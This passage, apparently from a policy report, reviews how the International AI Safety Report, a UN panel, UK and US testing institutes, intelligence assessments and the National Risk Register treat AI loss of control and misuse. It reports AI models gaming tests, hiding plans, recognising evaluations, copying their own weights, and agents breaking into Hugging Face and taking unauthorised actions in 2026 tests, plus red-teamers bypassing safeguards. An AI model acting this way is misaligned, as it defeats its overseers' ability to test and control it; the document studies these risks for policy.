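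For the first condition, they listed ten capabilities, including deception, self-replication, offensive hacking and a system's awareness of its own situation. For the second, they explained how a system can acquire aims that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the program learned to go there. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it. In another experiment, people short of time rated summaries written by an AI system, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations.

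The main new evidence concerned OpenAI's o1 model, released in late 2024. OpenAI had tested it, or paid others to test it, for all ten capabilities. One outside organisation reported that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means evading oversight to reach a goal. The team described the overall advance since May as "modest".

The language changed more than that evidence justified. The risk that some experts had considered "low-likelihood" in May became a "modest-likelihood" one in January, although the team cited no survey showing that anyone had changed their mind. They also changed how they described the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which had itself stayed the same. In May they noted that its signatories did not explicitly refer to loss of control, and in January they wrote that loss of control was "among the concerns" that led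 people to sign. Neither change came from new research, but both made the danger sound better supported.

The January report made one substantive change. Bengio's team now judged that nobody could rule out systems capable of escaping control within several years if AI progress was extremely rapid, but that such systems were unlikely in that time if progress was slower. By giving a conditional judgement and explaining the steps behind it, the team acknowledged that loss of control was possible, where GO-Science had hedged. The judgement is still hard to use because the team thought progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

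The International AI Safety Report was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a newer model, o3, that were well above any the writing team had seen. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added a note asking people to read the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities". New developments continued to put the report out of date through 2025, and the team issued two short updates that autumn, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk and one in November on safeguards.

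By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had more evidence from experiments on real models. Models more often told tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests, and some had learned to conceal their plans to exploit them. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the chance copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. The team also cited tests by the British institute in which models did well at some of the tasks involved in self-replication and unevenly at others. They stressed that these behaviours were rudimentary and that models which showed them usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

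The second edition also gave more attention to where people use a system. A model has more opportunities to copy itself when it has permission to run a company's cloud servers than when it only answers customers' questions. Looking at the setting is useful to governments because they can restrict a model's permissions without settling what goals, if any, it has.

The 2026 edition is calmer in tone than the January 2025 edition, though the evidence is stronger. The executive summary omits the range of expert opinion and reports only that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. Bengio's team had reached the same conclusion in both earlier editions, but it had become less reassuring because it depends partly on tests, and models were getting better at recognising tests. The team acknowledged that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The conclusion may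 still have been correct at the end of 2025, since agents were also visibly making basic errors in everyday work.

The Lords had asked about warning signs, and the ten capabilities are a start on a list. But in January 2025 experts did not know which combinations would be enough for a system to escape control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still counted the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps, so McLean's answer of November 2023 was still broadly right.

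### Biological weapons

The passages on biological weapons changed faster. In May 2024, Bengio's team found "no strong evidence" that current systems could help someone develop such weapons. The few studies comparing AI with an internet search had mixed results, and none measured help with practical laboratory work. The team thought future threats were hard to rule out. It excluded chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little research on them.

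In January 2025 the team brought in chemical weapons and judged the nuclear and radiological danger to be lower, because the materials are so hard to obtain. It also had new results for o1:

- Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time.
- They preferred its laboratory instructions to those of PhD-level experts 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4.
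- Its accuracy on questions about releasing a biological weapon was 80%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a model released four months earlier.

OpenAI raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report cautioned that even with a good plan, building a weapon still requires materials, expertise and skilled physical work. The AI-generated instructions also left out important safety details, such as a warning that one stage of an experiment would produce an explosive.

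OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, the people most discussions of this risk are about, and an expert's preference for one written plan over another does not show that a novice could carry out either. The team noted the lack of testing, and its key points call the practical value for novices uncertain. But elsewhere in the same section it wrote that the evidence suggests AI amplifies the risk by "helping novices" create or obtain existing weapons.

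By the 2026 edition, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. These precautions, taken in 2025, shifted the burden of proof from 2024, when reviewers took some reassurance from finding no good evidence that AI helped. Test scores had also risen, so the change was more than a shift in the standard of proof, but a company's decision to be careful is weaker evidence than a trial in which novices try to do the work.

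The danger also extends beyond chatbots. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the 2026 findings by the London think tank BISI, reports that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse.

### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, and evidence about its risks takes time to gather, so governments often have to decide before much of that evidence exists. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm arrives, or it may be too late to prevent it.

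Suppose a regulator read the o1 results in January 2025 and considered banning the release of any new model until novices had tried to use it in a real laboratory. The results compared written plans, so the rule might hold back useful medical software to prevent something beginners couldn't do anyway. But if the regulator first commissioned its own trial, that might take a year, and companies would release several better models in the meantime. If one of them published its model's weights, nobody could recall the copies. By the time the trial produced reliable results, hardly anyone would still be using the model it tested.

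The team described two arrangements that might ease the problem. Under the first, companies or governments decide in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguards, so they can act sooner when it appears. Under the second, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The first works only if tests detect the danger, and the 2026 edition gave more reason to doubt that they will. The second puts the burden of proof on developers, who would no doubt respond that it is very difficult to prove a general-purpose system safe.

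The two mistakes are not always equally serious. If the AI risk proved to be small, a government that had tightened the screening of DNA orders, as the White House science office set out to do in 2024, would lose little, while a long halt to AI development would lose far more. Policymakers have to compare such losses case by case, and the review cannot do it for them because it is not allowed to make recommendations. In 2026 the review described the danger of early action a little more strongly, warning that it could be "even harmful" as well as ineffective.

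### Authors, sources and wording

Bengio had warned publicly about loss of control before he became chair, so a sceptic might suspect that the conclusions were settled before the evidence was reviewed. The contributors included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have written together against inflated claims about AI, and this partly addresses the concern. Narayanan advised on all three editions, and Kapoor helped write both full editions. The team also points to its review process, in which government nominees, senior researchers, companies and campaign groups read drafts, though the writers decide which comments to accept.

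The mix of writers has also shifted. Each full edition names 28 writers, not counting the chair, lead writers and chapter leads. In January 2025, 17 of them listed a university affiliation, and in 2026 only 13 did. The newcomers include people from Forethought, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which all work on the risks or long-term effects of advanced AI. They are an obvious choice for a report on emerging risks, but they make the team less representative of computer science, so readers should probably give its agreement on the importance of those risks a little less weight.

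The quality of the sources is a bigger problem. For the interim report, the team accepted work that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly, but promised to use only high-quality sources. Its criteria included clear methods, frank discussion of limitations and fair consideration of objections. In the January 2025 report, much of the new material about language models, on both biological weapons and loss of control, came from a single OpenAI document about a product the company was selling.

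The team marked many references to company publications with an asterisk and warned, in the section on loss of control, that economic incentives may bias what companies report about their own systems. It had few other sources to use. If it had waited for peer-reviewed studies of o1, the best model then available, it would have had nothing to report about that model.

The executive summary is less open about the source of its evidence. It describes "new experiments" in which an AI system sometimes did better than human experts at planning biological weapons, and adds that "in response" one company raised its risk rating. It does not mention that the company had reported the experiments itself.

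The wording can also hide how many experts hold each view. When Bengio's team wrote that some experts consider loss of control implausible and some consider it likely, "some" could have meant five people or 50. An anonymous poll of the 96 contributors, with a fixed period and a clear definition, would have taken a few days and shown whether the sceptics were a small minority or half the group. The team's best defence is its warning in the interim report that opinions are no substitute for research, and a poll of people chosen for other reasons would prove little about the risk itself. For the 2026 edition, the team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, but on how capable AI will become, not on how likely loss of control is.

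### The United Nations panel

The UN's review came from its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the secretary-general convened in 2023. The body's final report, published in September 2024, drew on a survey of how concerned experts were about various harms from AI. Concern is a poor guide to probability, because someone can be very worried about a disaster they think is unlikely. The report's more lasting effect was on the UN's institutions. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, says one of the body's recommendations led directly to the UN's new scientific panel.

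The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and they must report every year. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

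Bengio also leads this panel, as co-chair with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records the two at the launch of its first report on 1 July 2026. The panel's scope is much wider than that of his other review. It covers the economy, security, the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, according to UN News (2026). Several of these are subjects that Seoighe had wanted in 2024.

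The panel's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In February, Bengio had also called this gap "a critical challenge" in a statement printed in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The two reviews share a leader and presumably much of their literature, so a government should not count them as independent findings.

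The panel also took up the evidence dilemma. According to the version of its summary that the research blog beSpacific reposted as *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it". The summary's account of the dilemma does not mention the drawbacks of acting too early. António Guterres, the secretary-general, went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait". He is free to make that political judgement, but it accompanied the report of a panel whose mandate is to avoid such judgements.

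The United Nations (2026) called this preliminary report the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, although Bengio's other series had begun two years earlier, with nominees from 30 countries. The UN panel has a broader membership and was appointed by the General Assembly, which may give it more influence with governments that were not at Bletchley. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

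## Intelligence assessments and government testing of AI systems

Governments also have evidence that is never published in journals. Intelligence agencies collect secret information about people who may intend harm, and testing institutes examine AI models with the companies' permission, sometimes before release. Both deal with systems that exist or soon will, so their judgements are easier to check than a scenario for 2030. Both are much better suited to assessing what a person could do with AI than what an AI system might do against everyone's wishes.

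### A threat assessment with an 18-month horizon

Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which presented the Bletchley papers, that the government was taking the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence community. That assessment is almost certainly the third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which names no author. Officials drew on research, intelligence assessments, expert views and open sources, but did not indicate which source supports which judgement, so readers cannot tell whether a statement about terrorists, for example, rests on intelligence or a newspaper article.

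Officials thought AI was hard to assess because it was advancing quickly, had very broad uses and lacked agreed measures of performance. They therefore covered only the main risks and looked no further than 2025. At one point they called this period "the next 18 months", which would have ended in April 2025. They also excluded military uses of AI, without giving a reason. In their section on threat actors, they discussed criminals, terrorists, activists and people acting alone, but not hostile states, which have the most money and skill.

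Their main judgement was that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They expected digital crime, such as fraud and hacking, to be the most likely and most damaging danger. They said AI could help attackers write convincing phishing messages but was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

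Officials wrote that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. The groups would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and rarely write down. Officials noted that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up. But they thought terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

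In this report's terms, the assessments admitted misuse as a risk, because they described the route and the obstacles and attached a likelihood to one of them. But they did not estimate how many people an attack might kill, so a minister would have learned that misuse was a serious possibility but not whether it could be catastrophic.

Annex B never mentions loss of control. It comes closest when it refers to unanticipated risks from the "lack of predictability of AI systems". The UK government had defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", and its officials asked which groups wanted to do harm and how much AI would help them. A misaligned AI system has no recruits, bank accounts or telephone calls for an agency to monitor. The short time horizon left little other reason to consider such a system, because concern about loss of control was mainly about later, more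 capable systems.

Sunak blurred this difference in his speech. He introduced the papers as a stark warning, went through weapons, terrorism and cyber-attacks, and then added that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. A listener could easily have concluded that the intelligence agencies had also warned of losing control, but only the other two papers, by GO-Science and the science department, discussed it.

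### How the forecasts turned out

The best public evidence for checking Annex B is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025.

| Forecast in October 2023 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI development was unlikely to slow down | Correct |
| Generative AI was unlikely (25–35%) to fully automate hacking | Correct on the test evidence: the best models completed some expert-level tasks but mostly failed beyond the easiest early stage of a simulated attack |
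| Open-source models were highly unlikely (10–20%) to overtake the leading commercial ones | Correct, but they were only four to eight months behind |
| Barriers to weapons would persist, though AI might lower them faster | Supported for know-how: models helped people without expertise plan and carry out difficult laboratory work |
| Risks to politics and society would become as significant as digital risks | Unclear: models had become more persuasive, but people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet |

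The officials' forecasting record is good, with some qualifications. Tests measured what models could do, which doesn't establish how criminals and spies used them. An event with a 25–35% chance usually doesn't happen, so one correct forecast of "unlikely" is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Officials also made some forecasts that were almost sure to be right, such as that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge. Much of their accuracy came from looking only a short time ahead, which also excluded the more extreme scenarios.

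### The cyber centre's later assessments

Three months later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends the country against hacking, provided the missing assessment of hostile states. Its analysts apply the probability yardstick to every judgement, so readers don't have to work out what a phrase like "highly unlikely" means, as they do with GO-Science's use of it.

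The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) divided attackers into three tiers and estimated how much AI would help each at different stages of an attack. Novice criminals and activists would gain most from better phishing, because they started from a low base. Only the most capable states had a realistic possibility (40–50%) of getting help with advanced malware, because they might have enough malicious code to train a model on. No tier would get more than minimal help in moving through a network after breaking in. Overall, AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years.

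The analysts assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during that time, giving artificial general intelligence as an example of such a breakthrough. They made this assumption so that they could estimate everything else, and advised readers to keep it under review. Because they assumed there would be no breakthrough rather than concluding that one was improbable, the assessment is not evidence that radical change was unlikely.

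The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025 and did not repeat that assumption. It covered only break-ins to computer systems. Analysts judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved.

The NCSC's analysts were more worried about speed. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. A hospital that takes three weeks to install a security update might have escaped attack in the past, but it would be an easy target for someone who can search for every unpatched machine in an afternoon. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged. It did not estimate how many people might die if those systems failed, which is the kind of impact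 that officials who compile the National Risk Register have to score.

### Homeland Security and the route to a weapon

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats required by President Biden's October 2023 order. The office was not asked to assess loss of control. It completed the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it in June, according to MeriTalk.

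The office warned that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Attackers would still need a laboratory, but they might get around this, perhaps anonymously, by using "cloud labs", which run experiments that customers order remotely. The office also thought weak enforcement of existing safety rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make accidents in legitimate research more likely.

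Its recommendations covered several stages of weapon development. It recommended that developers keep sensitive chemical and biological data out of the public material used to train language models, that cloud labs face closer oversight, and that developers of specialised biology models take more care over which code and model weights they release. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, called this approach "pathway defeat" in an interview with Nover for *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*.

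Officials had a rough account of how a biological weapon could be built, the kind of engineer's description that McLean had found missing for AI catastrophes in general. People had tried to build such weapons long before AI, so the office could ask which known steps AI made easier. This is probably the main reason it could offer specific remedies without knowing how likely an attack was.

Callahan gave Nover only a general view of the likelihood, calling any threat from weapons of mass destruction "low probability, but high impact". She had become less worried after studying AI, partly because making a weapon remains physically hard. Her office focused on chemical and biological threats because AI was more advanced in those fields and the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological ones. The limited public discussion of nuclear risk therefore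 reflected a division of labour and is not evidence that officials had dismissed it.

### How test results became advice

Sunak justified a British testing institute by arguing that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework". For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies could then fix weak safeguards before release, and officials could use the findings in policy and national security work.

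The influence is sometimes visible in ministers' own words. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who wrote in December 2025 that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". AISI's trends report, published at almost the same time, uses nearly identical phrases. This shows that technical staff and ministers were working from a common text, though it does not prove that the minister had thought hard about the subject.

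The trends report draws on tests of more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It shows how fast the technology has improved, but AISI did not name the models or the companies, so readers cannot tell whose product is the most dangerous.

| Subject | What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | More than 280 open-ended questions; experts with PhDs scored 38% | 40% below the experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above them in 2025 |
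| Laboratory troubleshooting | Questions about experiments that go wrong; experts scored 44% in biology | First model to beat the experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above them in 2025 |
| Cyber | Tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% on average in 2025 |
| Autonomy | Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |

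The comparisons with experts are relative, so a troubleshooting score almost 90% above the experts' 44% means that the best models scored a little over 80%. The experts' low scores also show how difficult the questions were.

### From answering questions to helping novices

AISI's studies of people are more informative about misuse than its question sets, because a model that answers questions well might still be useless to a beginner. In one study, people without a scientific background used either an AI model or the internet alone to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

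The effect is large, but an odds ratio does not show how many people succeeded. If 5% of the internet group had written workable instructions, the ratio would imply that about 20% of the AI group had. A security official would worry much more if 20% had succeeded with the internet, because the same ratio would then imply about 54% with AI.

Instructions are also easier to write than to follow. AISI had staff check selected AI-written instructions in a laboratory, and some of its internal studies had novices do the practical work. It reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The trends report does not give success rates for these studies. The novices who used the model more may also have been more determined, in which case they might have done better anyway.

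Even so, this was the kind of evidence that Bengio's reviewers had found missing in January 2025, and the fear about novices was no longer just a guess based on exam scores. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to complete the whole design.

Companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring conversations. AISI's experts found a way past these safeguards in every system they tested. But the time they needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading models released six months apart. That protection does not extend to models whose weights anyone can download, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards.

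The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber-attack tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. It also built a simulated computer network that takes nine stages to attack. Of the first three stages, models increasingly completed the easiest, but their success on the other two remained low. Some models had the skills for parts of an attack but were not yet good at combining them.

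### Why loss of control was harder to test

AISI went further on loss of control than the threat assessors had. It described a worst case in which people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of advanced AI, and it tested models for some of the abilities this would require. On simplified versions of 11 tasks related to self-replication, the best result was under 5% in early 2023, but two models scored over 60% in summer 2025.

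AISI thought a model was unlikely to succeed at copying itself across the internet in the real world. It grouped the tasks into four stages, which a model would have to complete in order without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. But models did worse at the later stages, and real companies have defences that the tests left out.

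Staff also examined whether models might deliberately do badly in tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. Some models could do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had done it without being told, and found none. In a few cases a model identified the situation as a test and acted differently. Staff acknowledged their monitoring might miss subtler behaviour.

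AISI thus measured some factors that could contribute to loss of control, but it hedged on the scenario itself and did not estimate its likelihood. To assess misuse, a tester can compare a group of people given a model with a group given the internet. The intent to do harm comes from a person, and police and intelligence agencies have long experience of judging human intent. To assess loss of control, the tester also needs to know what a model would try to do outside the test, which test scores do not reveal.

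### What a capability test leaves out

Risk depends on much more than capability. Even if a model gives excellent advice on growing a virus, the danger depends on how many people want to use that advice for harm, whether they can buy the materials, how many make a fatal mistake, and whether the police find them first. AISI measured none of these factors and stated that its report "should not be read as a forecast". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) similarly describes the work as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

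The scores can also be too low. AISI often could not retrain the models it tested, and it did not always give them as much computing time or as many tools as a determined attacker might. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's cyber score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The tests may therefore understate what a skilled attacker could get a model to do and overstate how well it would perform in a messy, well-defended setting, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

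McLean had expected the institute to provide experiments that other scientists could repeat. AISI published some of its methods but withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody could use them as a guide. This was reasonable, but it means outsiders must take some of the most important results on trust.

### New names in London and Washington

Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

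Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said much the same in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. That may describe what the staff did, but it does not match Sunak's promise in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the change as a move from safety towards national security.

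Loss of control stayed within AISI's remit. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI had one team working on ways to stop AI systems undermining human control and another funding alignment research. The government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency. In its July 2025 report, RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting an incident and plans for containing one.

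In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said his service needed to consider future autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, a possibility Annex B had not mentioned two years earlier. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm.

The United States made a bigger change on 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist what Lutnick considered burdensome regulation by other governments.

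The statement does not mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include. A tester can show that a model explains how to make a chemical weapon, but nobody can show in the same way that a future model would escape human control. An agency that waits for a demonstration will therefore tend to study the danger late. But the statement lists risks only as examples, and the following month the administration's AI Action Plan called for research on controlling AI systems.

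Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name. The statement kept the work on weapons and cyber-attacks, which fits MacKenzie's view, but Carvao's view fits better on loss of control.

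### The tests of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The NCSC had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely (a 25–35% chance) before 2027, and had considered only attacks that people choose to make. Experts could dispute whether this attack was "advanced", and the forecast allowed for such an event, but nobody had intended it. In August, AISI reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test (The Insider, *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*). AISI found no real damage, but said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting (quoted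 in Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). Until then, its evidence on loss of control had come mostly from asking models to show what they could do. AISI still had no power to approve or ban a model, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

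## The UK National Risk Register and the Chronic Risks Analysis

To decide how much to prepare for possible emergencies, British officials largely use the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified ranking of them, and its public version, the National Risk Register. They score every emergency for likelihood and impact, but they do not score chronic risks. They classified AI as a chronic risk in both 2023 and 2025, so neither document gives an official estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

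### How an emergency gets its score

The process starts with a lead department, which is responsible for a risk because it already handles the subject. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the science department would be the obvious lead for AI. The risk must be acute, meaning an event severe enough to need an emergency response.

The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after officials have discarded highly unlikely variations. A flood planner might describe a tidal surge that breaks the defences along one stretch of coast, but not one that floods the whole coast at once. This step matters for AI because GO-Science had reported that many experts thought human extinction very improbable. A department that accepted that view would exclude extinction then, before anyone scored the risk.

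Officials next estimate how likely the scenario is within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious attacks because an attacker's plans can change quickly. For attacks, officials consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They then score the impact on several measures, including deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services. The likelihood and impact scales both run from 1 to 5.

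| Score | Likelihood within the window | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | Up to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

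Experts from inside and outside government, including the departments' chief scientific advisers, challenge the scenario and the scores. The Cabinet Office plots the results on a matrix of likelihood against impact and publishes a version that leaves out or groups together the most sensitive material.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published on 16 January 2025, was the first edition to draw on what the Cabinet Office calls a "dynamic assessment process", in which officials reassess risks more often than before. This removes one practical objection to scoring AI, that the technology would have changed before the next revision.

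### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its probability is an assumption that nobody in government has endorsed. Suppose AI agents working inside a large cloud company copy themselves to other machines and resist attempts to remove them. Over several weeks they disrupt hospitals and the electricity supply, and 2,000 people in Britain die. Nobody intended this, so officials would presumably use the five-year window.

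If the event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within five years is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵). It would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the register's matrix. The 2023 register gave a pandemic the same impact score but a likelihood score of 4.

The table changes the assumption and keeps everything else the same.

| Assumed chance each year | Chance over five years | Result |
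|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0005% | Below the one in 20,000 threshold, so no entry |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | Likelihood 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Likelihood 2 |
| 1% | 4.9% | Likelihood 3 |
| 5% | 23% | Likelihood 4 |
| 10% | 41% | Likelihood 5 |

Each boundary between the bands is five times the one below it, so two assessors who differ by a factor of two will often choose the same column. Experts on loss of control differ by far more. Bengio's reviewers found that some thought it implausible and others thought it likely. The choices of such a group could span every column of the matrix, and some members might want the risk left off altogether.

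The example also assumes that the danger is the same every year, which suits earthquakes better than a technology that keeps improving. Suppose the chance is 0.01% in the first year and triples each year after that. Over five years it comes to about 1.2%, which scores 3. If the chance stayed at 0.01% a year, the five-year total would be 0.05%, which scores 1. Two assessors who agree about today's systems could therefore give different scores only because they disagree about how fast the danger is growing.

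The choice of time window can also change the score. If a criminal released the agents on purpose, officials might treat the event as malicious and assess its likelihood over only two years. The same 0.1% a year would then give a total probability just under 0.2%, and the likelihood score would fall from 2 to 1.

A different problem with the impact scale is that it stops at 1,000 deaths. An event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed the whole British population of about 67 million would both score 5. At a 0.5% likelihood, they would occupy the same square on the matrix, though the expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and 335,000 for the second. This is probably acceptable for emergency planning, since either event would overwhelm the hospitals. But a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention would need to know which event the square represented.

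### Why AI became a chronic risk

The August 2023 National Risk Register, published three months before the Bletchley summit, listed AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials gave harmful misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of what might go wrong, and promised a separate process for assessing chronic risks. The 2025 edition still listed AI as a chronic risk, and the separate process produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* that July.

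The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis defined chronic risks as lasting problems that gradually damage the economy, communities, national security or people's way of life. These problems can also make acute risks more likely or more serious. This is a reasonable description of AI in general, which affects fraud, employment, hacking and public debate at once and over many years. As with electricity, nobody could write a single reasonable worst-case scenario for all of its effects.

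Loss of control fits the definition of a chronic risk less well. Parts of it could happen gradually, as people hand over systems they no longer understand, but an AI system that resisted shutdown while it damaged the power supply would clearly be an emergency. Officials had classified AI as a whole, so the chronic label covered this scenario too.

The government avoids this problem when it handles other chronic risks. It classes climate change and antimicrobial resistance as chronic risks, and treats the heatwaves and floods that climate change makes worse, or an outbreak of a new infectious disease, as acute risks. Each entry in the UK Government analysis ends with a diagram of such connections. The AI diagram includes two acute risks, a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

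Misuse of AI can therefore influence a score indirectly. If officials came to believe that chatbots were helping terrorists grow pathogens, they could raise the likelihood of a biological attack without creating an entry for AI. The diagram shows no acute risk that loss of control could influence in this way, so officials who became more worried about it would have had no obvious score to change.

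### A method without probabilities

The Cabinet Office and GO-Science wrote the Chronic Risks Analysis together. It lists 26 risks in seven themes, from terrorism to plant pests. Every risk has an entry except end-to-end encryption, which officials described as "under review".

In her foreword, Angela McLean wrote that the analysis "sits parallel" to the register, which remains the government's main assessment of acute risks. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, called the analysis a snapshot and planned to publish a new one before the end of the parliament. That could be as late as 2029, which is a long time for an entry on frontier AI to go without an update.

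The Chronic Risks Analysis dropped probabilistic scoring on the grounds that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional assessments of probability and impact less effective. This reasoning makes sense for most of the listed risks. Britain's population is already ageing, so it would be pointless to ask how likely ageing is within five years. Planners need to know how fast it will happen and how it will affect hospitals and pensions. The same applies to AI-assisted fraud, which is already common.

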